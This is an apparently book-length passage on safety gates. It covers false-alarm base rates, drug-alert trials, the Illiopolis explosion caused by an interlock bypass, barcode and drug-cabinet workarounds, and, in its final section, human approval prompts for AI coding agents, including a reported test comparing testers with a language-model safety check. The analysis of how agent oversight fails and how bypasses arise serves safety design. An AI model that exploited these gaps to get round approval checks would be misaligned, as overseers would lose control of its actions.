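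New requirements may also leave old equipment unchanged. The Danish investigators asked EASA to make manufacturers evaluate an aborted landing with a bounce, but that requirement would apply only to aircraft not yet certified. For the existing fleet, they had to recommend separately that EASA make the new engine software compulsory. They could only encourage regulators to have the reversers reviewed on other aircraft already in service.

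## When refusing an action is itself dangerous

A gate protects people by refusing an action, so its designers assume that refusal leaves the system in a safe state. This assumption holds for a metal-stamping press, which harms nobody while it stands still. Most trains are also safe once stopped, although a burning train in a tunnel is not. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop to wait for a sensor to recover, and a patient who needs a drug now may get worse without it.

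### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A device is *fail-safe* if a breakdown leaves it in a state that does little or no harm. On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a pipe bursts or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. Similarly, if the cable to an old-fashioned railway signal breaks, gravity returns the arm to "danger".

The safe state depends on which danger the designer has in mind. During a power cut, an electrically locked door can unlock, which lets people escape a fire, or stay locked, which keeps intruders out. Engineers call the locked version *fail-secure*.

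A system with no safe resting state has to be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault. Some aircraft systems use two-out-of-three voting, so they keep working if one unit fails. If a second unit then fails, the disagreement between the remaining two shows that one is faulty but not which one, so the system switches itself off and the pilot takes over.

Spare units do not help if a rule wrongly stops all of them. On Ariane 5, such a rule shut down both inertial units over an error that would have been safer to ignore.

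A refusal can do the same damage as a breakdown, because either way the action does not happen. When a hospital's ordering system correctly applies a rule and blocks a prescription, the patient goes without the drug, just as if the software had crashed.

### A hard stop on a drug order

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots. Patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial, first published in 2010, of a gate against this combination at two Philadelphia hospitals.

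The trial assigned 985 clinicians to a new computer alert and 986 to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs. The alert was a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order, but a clinician could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

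Clinicians with the new alert avoided reordering the drug within 10 minutes, the desired response, in 111 of 194 cases (57 percent). Clinicians in the comparison group did so for 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered the alert (13.5 percent). Clinicians with the alert therefore reordered about half as often, in 43 percent of cases compared with 86.5 percent. Strom and Schinnar describe them as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure compares odds. The 10-minute limit may also favor the alert, since a pharmacist's call could come later. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

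The researchers also looked each month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- One critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- One patient received warfarin three days late.

The alerts had involved only 52 patients, so the delays affected about one in 13. The delayed patients' medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months of a planned seven. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the alert would work that it worried about the patients whose doctors would not have it.

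The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for those who urgently needed warfarin. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic.

It remains unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the alert apparently changed the response in about 85 cases. But the trial did not establish how many patients bled after taking both drugs, so nobody can compare any bleeding the alert prevented with the harm from the four disrupted treatments.

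Later research has not filled this gap. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 studies. The reviewers defined a hard stop as an alert that forbids the action or requires a third party to override it. A soft stop lets users proceed after acknowledging the alert and giving a reason. Four studies compared the two directly. In three of them the hard stop changed clinicians' behavior more effectively, but none of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

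Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. Randomized trials, the more rigorous design, found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). The Philadelphia trial counts as one of the eight, which illustrates that better prescribing doesn't establish that patients are better off.

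### Why most refusals can be wrong

An accurate gate can still be wrong nearly every time it refuses a request. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are dangerous, and it blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 5 percent of the safe ones.

- Dangerous requests refused: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Safe requests refused: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
- Share of refusals that are wrong: 4,995 ÷ (4,995 + 95) ≈ 98 percent

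People tend to guess a much lower figure because they overlook how rare dangerous requests are (the *base-rate fallacy*). Even if every dangerous request were caught, the figure would still be 98 percent. Reducing the false block rate changes it much more.

| Safe requests wrongly blocked | Number refused | Share of all refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 999 | 91.3% |
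| 0.1% | 100 | 51.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5% |

As a rule of thumb, most refusals are right only if the false block rate is lower than the share of requests that are dangerous. If 1 request in 10 were dangerous, only 32 percent of the original gate's refusals would be wrong. Making the workplace safer increases the share of refusals that are wrong. If training halved the number of dangerous requests, that share would rise from 98 to 99 percent.

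Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies the same reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a small site logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms are real when it raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are real.

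Alerts in use often have high error rates too. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, 2018) found that the share of drug-order alerts that were clinically relevant was mostly between 20 and 40 percent, but ranged from 8 to 83 percent. In air traffic control, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that, at centers handling traffic between airports, 62 percent of alerts about converging aircraft and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisance alerts. In an extreme case from West Africa, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false.

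A less sensitive gate produces fewer false blocks but misses more dangerous requests. Better information can improve this trade-off. In one study that Carli reviewed, adding laboratory results and a few other details raised the share of relevant alerts from 12 to 23 percent. Another study looked at an alert for drugs that can lower a patient's platelet count. The alert was correct 36 percent of the time when it fired at any count below a fixed limit, and 83 percent of the time when it required the count to have at least halved since the previous test.

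### What users learn from wrong refusals

In the worked example, someone who assumes that every refusal by the gate is a mistake will be right 98 times in 100. The operator at Tyler who restarted the Therac-25 after "Malfunction 54" had learned to make the same assumption because the machine often stopped harmlessly.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured how such habits form. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while working on another task, and an alarm flagged containers as faulty. In every condition, the alarm caught 80 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the good containers. The researchers varied only how common faults were, which changed the share of alarms that were true.

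Participants ended up responding to about 16 percent of alarms when 1 in 10 was true, and to nearly all of them when 7 in 10 were true. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Ignoring alarms was sensible in the experiment, because it left more time for the other task and participants lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless response. A real gate usually guards against something much worse than a lost minute, so the same habit can do far more harm.

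The habit was much weaker when participants could check an alarm against other data before responding. This was true even when checking took more effort, though a heavier workload affected the result. A refusal that shows the reading behind it, such as a patient's latest blood test, gives the user a similar chance to tell a real danger from a mistake.

Experienced staff may also behave differently from students in a laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 conflict alerts, of which 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves rather than relying on the alert. A user whose only information is the refusal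 lacks this protection against the effects of false alarms.

### Strict gates with exceptions, loose gates with recovery

The gate in the worked example refuses about 53 safe requests for every dangerous one it stops, so it is worth having only if a dangerous action does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, notes that the best threshold for a warning depends on how its users weigh missed dangers against false alarms, and that the only guidance so far has been to assume they weigh the two equally. Under that assumption, using this gate would be worse than having no gate.

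One answer is to keep the gate strict and provide a fast route for exceptions. Suppose a reviewer checks every refusal and promptly releases the safe requests, but also releases 10 percent of the dangerous ones by mistake. About 15 dangerous actions then go ahead: the 5 that the gate missed and about 10 that the reviewer released. But because 98 percent of the refusals are wrong, the reviewer may start approving requests by habit. If the reviewer released half of the dangerous requests, about 53 dangerous actions would go ahead.

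The other answer is to loosen the gate and improve recovery, so that staff detect dangerous actions and limit the damage afterwards. Suppose the looser gate catches only 60 of the 100 dangerous requests but wrongly blocks just 100 safe ones. Of the 40 dangerous requests that get through, 4 end in harm if staff correct 90 percent of them in time, and 20 if they correct half. If the damage is immediate and permanent, all 40 end in harm.

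A strict gate is the better choice when harm is quick and irreversible and a short wait does little harm. A radiation overdose cannot be undone, for example, but most patients can wait ten minutes for a physicist to check the machine. The exception route must be available whenever people need it and must work before waiting causes harm. Hospital drug cabinets often have an override for this reason, though overrides create other problems.

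An exception route also fails if nobody uses it. In Philadelphia, clinicians could phone the pharmacy, yet two patients waited three days for a drug. A hospital could guard against this by having a pharmacist follow up every blocked order still unresolved after an hour, so that treatment does not depend on the clinician remembering to call.

A looser gate is appropriate when harm develops slowly enough for staff to notice and treat it, especially if delaying the action is dangerous. The warfarin combination is a plausible case, because the risk of bleeding usually builds up over days and a blood test can reveal it. Penn Medicine, which runs the two hospitals, says that after the trial, when a clinician ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the order. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason. The comparison group's results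 suggest that such calls stop few of these orders, so monitoring patients afterwards has to provide much of the protection.

Designers can also make a refusal less dangerous. Carli cites advice that prescribing software should offer clinicians an alternative rather than stop them. If the Philadelphia alert had proposed a different antibiotic, a clinician could have avoided the interaction without leaving an infection untreated. The alternative needs its own check, since the patient may be allergic to it. The gate also must not block the step that would make the original request safe.

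## Bypasses, overrides and workarounds

A gate protects people only if there is no way around it. Designers provide a way around most industrial gates, called a *bypass*, because they expect staff to need it for testing, repairs or an emergency that the gate would make worse. An *override* is a bypass used for a single action. Staff also develop *workarounds*, unofficial practices that get past a gate or satisfy it only in form.

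### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

Five workers died at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, after an operator opened the bottom valve of a working reactor on 23 April 2004. The operator was one of the dead, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the events from survivors' accounts and the positions of valves and hoses.

The factory made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. After each batch, an operator washed out the reactor from the top, went down to the lower level, and opened a bottom valve and a drain valve to let the water out. An interlock held the bottom valve shut whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

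The same interlock blocked an emergency procedure. If a reaction overheated and other measures failed, operators were to open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one while the pressure was well above 10 psi. The factory's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had therefore added a bypass. An operator could unplug the valve from its controller and plug in an emergency air hose, which opened the valve at any pressure. A supervisor had to authorize this but did not have to be present. Anyone could reach the hose, and using it left no record.

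That night the operator was cleaning reactor D306. He apparently went down to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors and was making PVC at about 70 psi. He tried to open the bottom valve, and the interlock correctly kept it shut. He then connected the emergency hose, and about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped into the building. It exploded within about five minutes.

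If the operator believed he was at D306, he would have thought that the reactor in front of him held only water and that its valve was stuck. The panel was labeled with the reactor's number and showed the valve positions, but nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Operators there did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to find out. From the lower level, a valve held shut by a working interlock looks the same as a stuck one. If valves stuck more often than operators went to the wrong reactor, a fault was the more likely explanation, for the same reason that most refusals by an accurate gate can be wrong.

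The operators upstairs did not know about the hose either. They probably took the falling pressure for a malfunction, and they stayed to vent the reactor instead of evacuating.

### The warnings before the explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that both owners had had several chances to fix the bypass.

| Date and place | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, Illiopolis | A hazard review recommended a bypass that needed a supervisor's key, and a supervisor present whenever anyone defeated an interlock | Borden did neither |
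| 1999, Illiopolis | A second review considered an earlier accidental transfer and judged that another could be severe | Borden accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient |
| June 2003, Baton Rouge | An operator cleaning one reactor opened another, releasing about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride | Formosa locked the drain valves there and gave supervisors the keys |
| February 2004, Illiopolis | An operator used the air hose without permission and emptied a working reactor into another tank | Formosa retrained operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a new bypass design |

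Staff met several times after the February incident but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline. Managers at Illiopolis had also heard about Baton Rouge but thought it did not apply to them because the valve at Baton Rouge had no interlock.

The hose, like the electrician's switch on the water heater, mattered far more than the reliability of the interlock's parts. If operators used the hose 1 time in 10 when the interlock blocked them, the interlock would reduce the risk only tenfold, the minimum for SIL 1, even if its hardware never failed.

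Permission had also become harder to get. Borden had employed a group leader in each area who knew when the bypass was appropriate and could usually reach the supervisor. Formosa abolished these posts when it bought the factory in 2002, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

Requiring a key does not prevent an error if the key can be used on the wrong equipment. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks, and the cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator the other. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without seeing which reactor it would be used on. This followed the rules, which required someone to stay in the control room at all times. The cleaning operator then unlocked the valve on the wrong reactor, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

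### Bypasses with their own preconditions

Nuclear engineers treat a bypass as an action that needs its own gate. Their rule is in IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for the safety systems of nuclear power stations. The rule covers *operating bypasses*, which suspend a safety function that would interfere with a normal phase of operation.

In a common type of reactor, low coolant pressure starts an emergency injection of water because it may mean that a pipe has broken. Operators also lower the pressure deliberately when they shut the reactor down, and the injection would then be unwanted. They may block the injection, but only after the pressure has fallen below a set value.

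IEEE 603 requires the safety system to enforce such conditions automatically. If the conditions for a bypass do not hold, the system must prevent the bypass or start the safety function. If they held at first but stop holding, it must do one of three things:

- remove the bypass;
- restore the conditions that allowed it;
- start the safety function.

In the example, the block on the injection is removed automatically when the pressure rises above the set value again, so nobody has to remember to turn the protection back on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, NRC (2007), interprets automatic removal to mean that the reactor operator has no role in it.

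The only precondition for using the air hose at Illiopolis was a supervisor's approval. Borden had provided the hose for emergencies in which a reactor's pressure was out of control and another reactor was ready to receive its contents. A bypass that worked only when pressure was abnormally high and the drain valve was closed would have worked in such an emergency, but not on 23 April, because D310 was running normally and the operator wanted to drain it. Such a bypass would depend on correct pressure readings and valve signals, so it would also need to meet the measurement premise.

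Maintenance needs another kind of bypass, because technicians have to take sensors out of service to test them. Consider a reactor that has four measuring channels and shuts down if any two detect danger. The NRC notes that if one channel is bypassed, two of the remaining three must detect danger to cause a shutdown. The alternative is to hold the fourth channel at "danger" during the test, so that any one of the others can shut the reactor down. If each channel independently misses 1 percent of real dangers and wrongly detects danger in 2 percent of safe cases, bypassing the channel leaves a system that misses about 0.03 percent of dangers and shuts down unnecessarily in about 0.12 percent of safe cases. Holding the channel at "danger" reduces missed dangers to 0.0001 percent but raises unnecessary shutdowns to about 5.9 percent.

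| Fourth channel | Votes needed from the others | Dangers missed | False shutdowns in safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Any 2 of all 4 | 0.0004% | 0.23% |
| Bypassed | 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Set to "danger" | 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

The bypass makes a missed danger about 75 times as likely, although the risk is still small, so regulators have a reason to limit how long it lasts. Setting the channel to "danger" protects better but causes about 50 times as many false shutdowns as the bypass, which gives operators a reason to prefer the bypass.

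### Time limits, alarms and logs

Process plants bypass their safety systems too. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* points out that plants suspend safety functions and rely on manual procedures during start-ups and shutdowns, even though these are widely considered the most dangerous periods. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to account for when a bypass happens as well as how long it lasts. If a plant bypasses a function for 2 percent of the year, but 25 percent of the dangerous events happen during that time, the function is missing for 25 percent of them.

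The IEC's standard for process plants allows operation with a bypassed device if a hazards analysis has first shown that compensating measures are adequate, according to a clause quoted by the trade site Instrumentation Tools. Such a measure might be a person watching a separate gauge. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, adds that staff should be cautious about authorizing any bypass while the plant is unstable.

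A time limit mainly limits how long a forgotten bypass lasts. Suppose staff bypass a function six times a year for four hours each time, but one time in ten they forget to restore it and nobody notices for 30 days. The function is then out of service for about 454 hours a year, or 5.2 percent of the time. After the explosion, Formosa's three other plants began re-evaluating every bypass every 24 hours. If those checks caught every forgotten bypass, the total would fall to 36 hours a year, or 0.4 percent. An allow-everything setting in an AI coding agent is also a bypass that its user can forget to turn off.

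Automatic removal is better than a time limit if the system can detect when the bypass is no longer needed. Emerson's product page for its safety system, *DeltaV SIS*, describes start-up bypasses that end automatically once the process reaches normal operation, which is close to the nuclear rule. Repairs still need a time limit, because a pressure reading cannot show whether a technician has finished.

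An alarm alerts other people while a bypass is active. Instrumentation Tools' *SIS Bypass and Impairment* recommends a visible or audible signal. At Illiopolis, a toggle switch could disable the gas detectors, and the only sign was the position of the switch. If the air hose had had an alarm, the operators upstairs would have known that somebody had opened the valve by hand, and they might have evacuated.

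A log later shows how often people used a bypass and why. Nobody at Illiopolis could count the uses of the hose, so managers could not tell whether the February incident was unusual.

None of these three measures would have kept D310's valve shut, because the release began as soon as the operator used the hose. Keeping it shut required control over access, such as a key or a password. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a site-wide bypass policy like the one Formosa's other plants adopted, combined with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

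### Defeated machine guards

In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated from a survey that people had defeated about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. A typical device is a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a guard door. An operator can defeat it by leaving a spare door key in the switch, so the machine runs with the door open.

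The reasons for bypassing included saving time and doing jobs that were difficult with the guard closed, such as setting up the machine, clearing a jam or watching the tool cut. The estimate is 20 years old and comes from a survey rather than inspections of every machine. Even so, a few reckless workers probably can't account for a practice that affects a third of the devices.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard on guard interlocks, designers consider what an operator would gain by defeating a guard during each task in each operating mode. If a worker has to see the tool moving to adjust it, the designer can provide a mode that runs it slowly with the door open. The worker then has less reason to tamper with the interlock switch.

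### Barcodes on door frames

Hospitals use barcodes to check that a patient gets the right drug. A nurse scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the prescription. If either does not match, the nurse gets an alert but can override it.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analyzed override records, and identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they took unauthorized steps, such as muting the alarm, carrying several patients' scanned drugs on one cart, or scanning one package twice instead of scanning two.

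The researchers also found 31 probable causes, most of them connected with more than one workaround.

| Source of the problem | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The computer cart does not fit into the patient's room |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods |
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg dose |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep, and scanning would wake them |
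| Environment | 3 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |

Some of the obstacles came from attempts to improve compliance. On some packages, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

At four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the drugs they recorded in one month and for 4.2 percent of patient checks. They attributed 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides (77 percent) to unspecified scanning failures, and 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides (60 percent) to unreadable or missing wristbands. These figures suggest that equipment was the main problem, but they rely on the nurses' own explanations, and a scanning failure is an easy reason to give.

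The override records also miss some of the most worrying workarounds. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their belts, which let them scan a patient's barcode without going near the patient. The computer receives a valid code and records a correct check, so this leaves less trace than an openly recorded override. It also makes the gate's measurement unreliable, because a scanned barcode no longer shows who is in the bed.

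The scanners still prevented mistakes. Over a year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for instance by switching to the right drug or patient. This was nearly 4 in every 1,000 checks.

### Do workarounds lead to errors?

A Dutch study measured how often workarounds and medication errors occur together. In four hospitals, trained observers accompanied 272 nurses as they gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording. The study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), had assumed workarounds in 8 percent of cases. The observers found them in 3,633 cases, or 62.7 percent. (The abstract of the main results gives 66 percent.)

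Those results, published in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), show that the odds of an error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The ratio of error rates is smaller than the odds ratio and depends on how common errors are without workarounds. If 5 percent of doses without a workaround involved an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply about 14 percent with one. If 20 percent of doses without a workaround did, it would imply about 43 percent.

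The study cannot show that the workarounds caused the errors. In 78 percent of the errors, the patient did not get a prescribed drug. A barcode check can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug, but it does not ensure that every prescribed drug is given. Skipping the scan could lead to a missed dose if the nurse also does not check the list of drugs that are due. Overwork could also make nurses more likely both to skip scans and to miss doses.

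A second analysis of the same data supports the idea that workload matters. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. They were 3.6 times as high in the evening as in the early morning. The nurse's experience made no significant difference.

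### The cabinet override at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She was anxious about being in the machine, so a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from an electronic drug cabinet, which releases a drug if a pharmacist has approved it for that patient.

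Vaught typed "VE" for Versed, but the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and the generic name for Versed is midazolam. When she could not find Versed, she used the override, which opened a much larger list of drugs. She typed "VE" again and chose vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

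The override removed the check on whether the drug matched the prescription, and the imaging area had no barcode reader to provide a second automatic check. There were still clues that the drug was the wrong one. Vecuronium comes as a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed is already a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralyzing agent.

Vaught admitted the mistake immediately. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. A hospital witness testified at her trial that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017, but that the hospital had resolved them weeks before the death.

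Cabinet makers later changed the override search. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US charity, had recommended that users type at least five letters of a drug's name to find it. Omnicell, which made Vanderbilt's cabinets, added this as an option in 2020, and its competitor BD announced in 2022 that it would make a five-letter search standard.

Typing "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium, so the change prevents this particular mistake. It does not separate prednisone from prednisolone, which share their first eight letters, and it produces more failed searches when nurses misspell names. The first failure also remains, because someone who types a brand name into a cabinet that recognizes only generic names still gets no result and may conclude that an override is necessary. A cabinet that recognized both names would have shown midazolam on the first attempt.

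### Careless staff or a gate that does not fit the work

Each of these cases can be explained as staff breaking a rule they knew, or as people getting used to going around a gate because it did not fit the work.

Some evidence favors the first. At Illiopolis the rule about permission was clear. Formosa had repeated it in training after the February incident, although investigators could not determine whether this operator had attended. Vaught missed a warning on the vial itself. Some of the barcode workarounds, such as carrying several patients' drugs together, mainly saved time. Dutch nurses gave more than a third of the doses without a workaround, so following the procedure was at least sometimes practical.

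The second explanation accounts better for how common workarounds are and when they happen. If carelessness were the main cause, workarounds should depend more on the nurse than on the number of patients. In the Dutch data, workload had a large effect and experience had no significant effect, though experience is only a rough guide to how careful someone is. The hospitals' procedures also had gaps. One hospital had no instructions for patients without a barcode, another had none for patients who were asleep or away, and two had none for doses of half a tablet.

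A more recent Norwegian study of 44 nurses, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), still found widespread problems with barcode systems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, reports that barcode technology can easily lose its benefits when it fits poorly with clinical work.

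None of these studies directly compared changing the gate in some places with retraining staff in others. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but they give no figures. They also doubt that repeating the rules will help, and argue that following a procedure should almost always be easier than avoiding it.

Both explanations can be true of the same event. The operator at Illiopolis broke a rule, and the factory had also given him a hose that could open any reactor at any pressure. Punishing or retraining him would have affected only him, while a bypass that checked the reactor would have protected against the same mistake by any later operator.

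## Human approval as a precondition

At Illiopolis, the only condition on the emergency air hose was a supervisor's permission. Many gates around AI agents also depend on a person's permission, and let a tool call go ahead if the user clicks "approve". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval in this way.

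An approval is supposed to mean that the user noticed the request, understood what the action would do, and had the authority to allow it. The gate receives only the click, which looks the same whether or not any of this is true. A busy user may click without reading. Another may read a command carefully without realizing that it will delete a folder. An employee may knowingly let an agent send customer records to an outside company, although only the employer can authorize that. In each case the measurement premise fails, as it did when nurses scanned a patient's barcode from a door frame.

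The probabilities of these steps multiply. If a user reads half of all requests, recognizes the danger in half of the dangerous ones they read, and refuses nine out of ten of those, they stop 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 22 percent, of dangerous actions. Prompts that made every danger clear would only double that figure, because the user would still read only half of the requests.

### Phone permissions

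Researchers first encountered this problem on smartphones. In 2011, before installing an app, an Android phone listed what the app would be able to do, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reported an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both studies, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42 percent did not know that such lists existed.

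The survey also asked three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3 percent of respondents got all three right. The questions were hard, and Felt and colleagues had one answer wrong themselves until they discovered that any app could view the photo library without permission. The permission lists were still of some use, as one in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when a permission had made them cancel an installation.

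Phones later began showing a permission prompt when an app first requested a type of data, then applied the user's answer to every later request. Users could better understand why the app needed the data, but only for the first request. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75 percent came while the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Someone who lets an app see their location while looking for a bus stop may not expect it to keep checking overnight.

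The researchers then showed participants some of the requests apps had made while they were using their phones. Participants would have blocked 29 percent of the requests from apps they could see and 43 percent from apps they could not. Asking for approval every time would have been impractical, because even the most sensitive types of request came about 213 times an hour.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a person's first answer to a permission request predicts their later ones. Once a day for about six weeks, participants answered a prompt on their phones about whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The analysis covered 131 people and 4,224 answers. A person's first answer for a given app and type of data matched their later answers about 84 percent of the time.

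That average combines two different groups. Slightly more than half of the participants allowed or refused nearly everything, so their first answer was right about 93 percent of the time. The others varied their answers with the circumstances, and for them the figure was 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Asking again whenever an app moved out of sight did not help this group, so their decisions depended on more than whether the app was visible. The answers had no effect on the phone, which may have made refusing easier than it would be if an app stopped working. However, real first requests often reveal nothing sensitive, so a phone may apply an answer about harmless information to a later request for sensitive information.

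### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate is little evidence of how carefully users read the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Finding out whether users catch dangerous commands requires testing them with some.

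Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a dedicated test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

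Anthropic also reports that the automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to agree would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the check alone. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, perhaps because those commands were also harder for people to recognize, which would make this a common-cause failure.

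Stopping 13.6 percent of dangerous actions gives a risk reduction factor of 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16, far below the roughly 10 that HSE assumes for a person responding to an alarm.

The testers also blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. People do not forget what a command does during a session, so the most likely explanation is that they stopped reading the prompts, much as the Therac-25's operator had got used to pressing "proceed". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

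The 13.6 percent is hard to apply outside the test environment. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a machine set up for a study was disposable. A developer working on a company's only copy of a database has much more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and the command was plainly dangerous, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results while announcing that the automatic check would become the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out.

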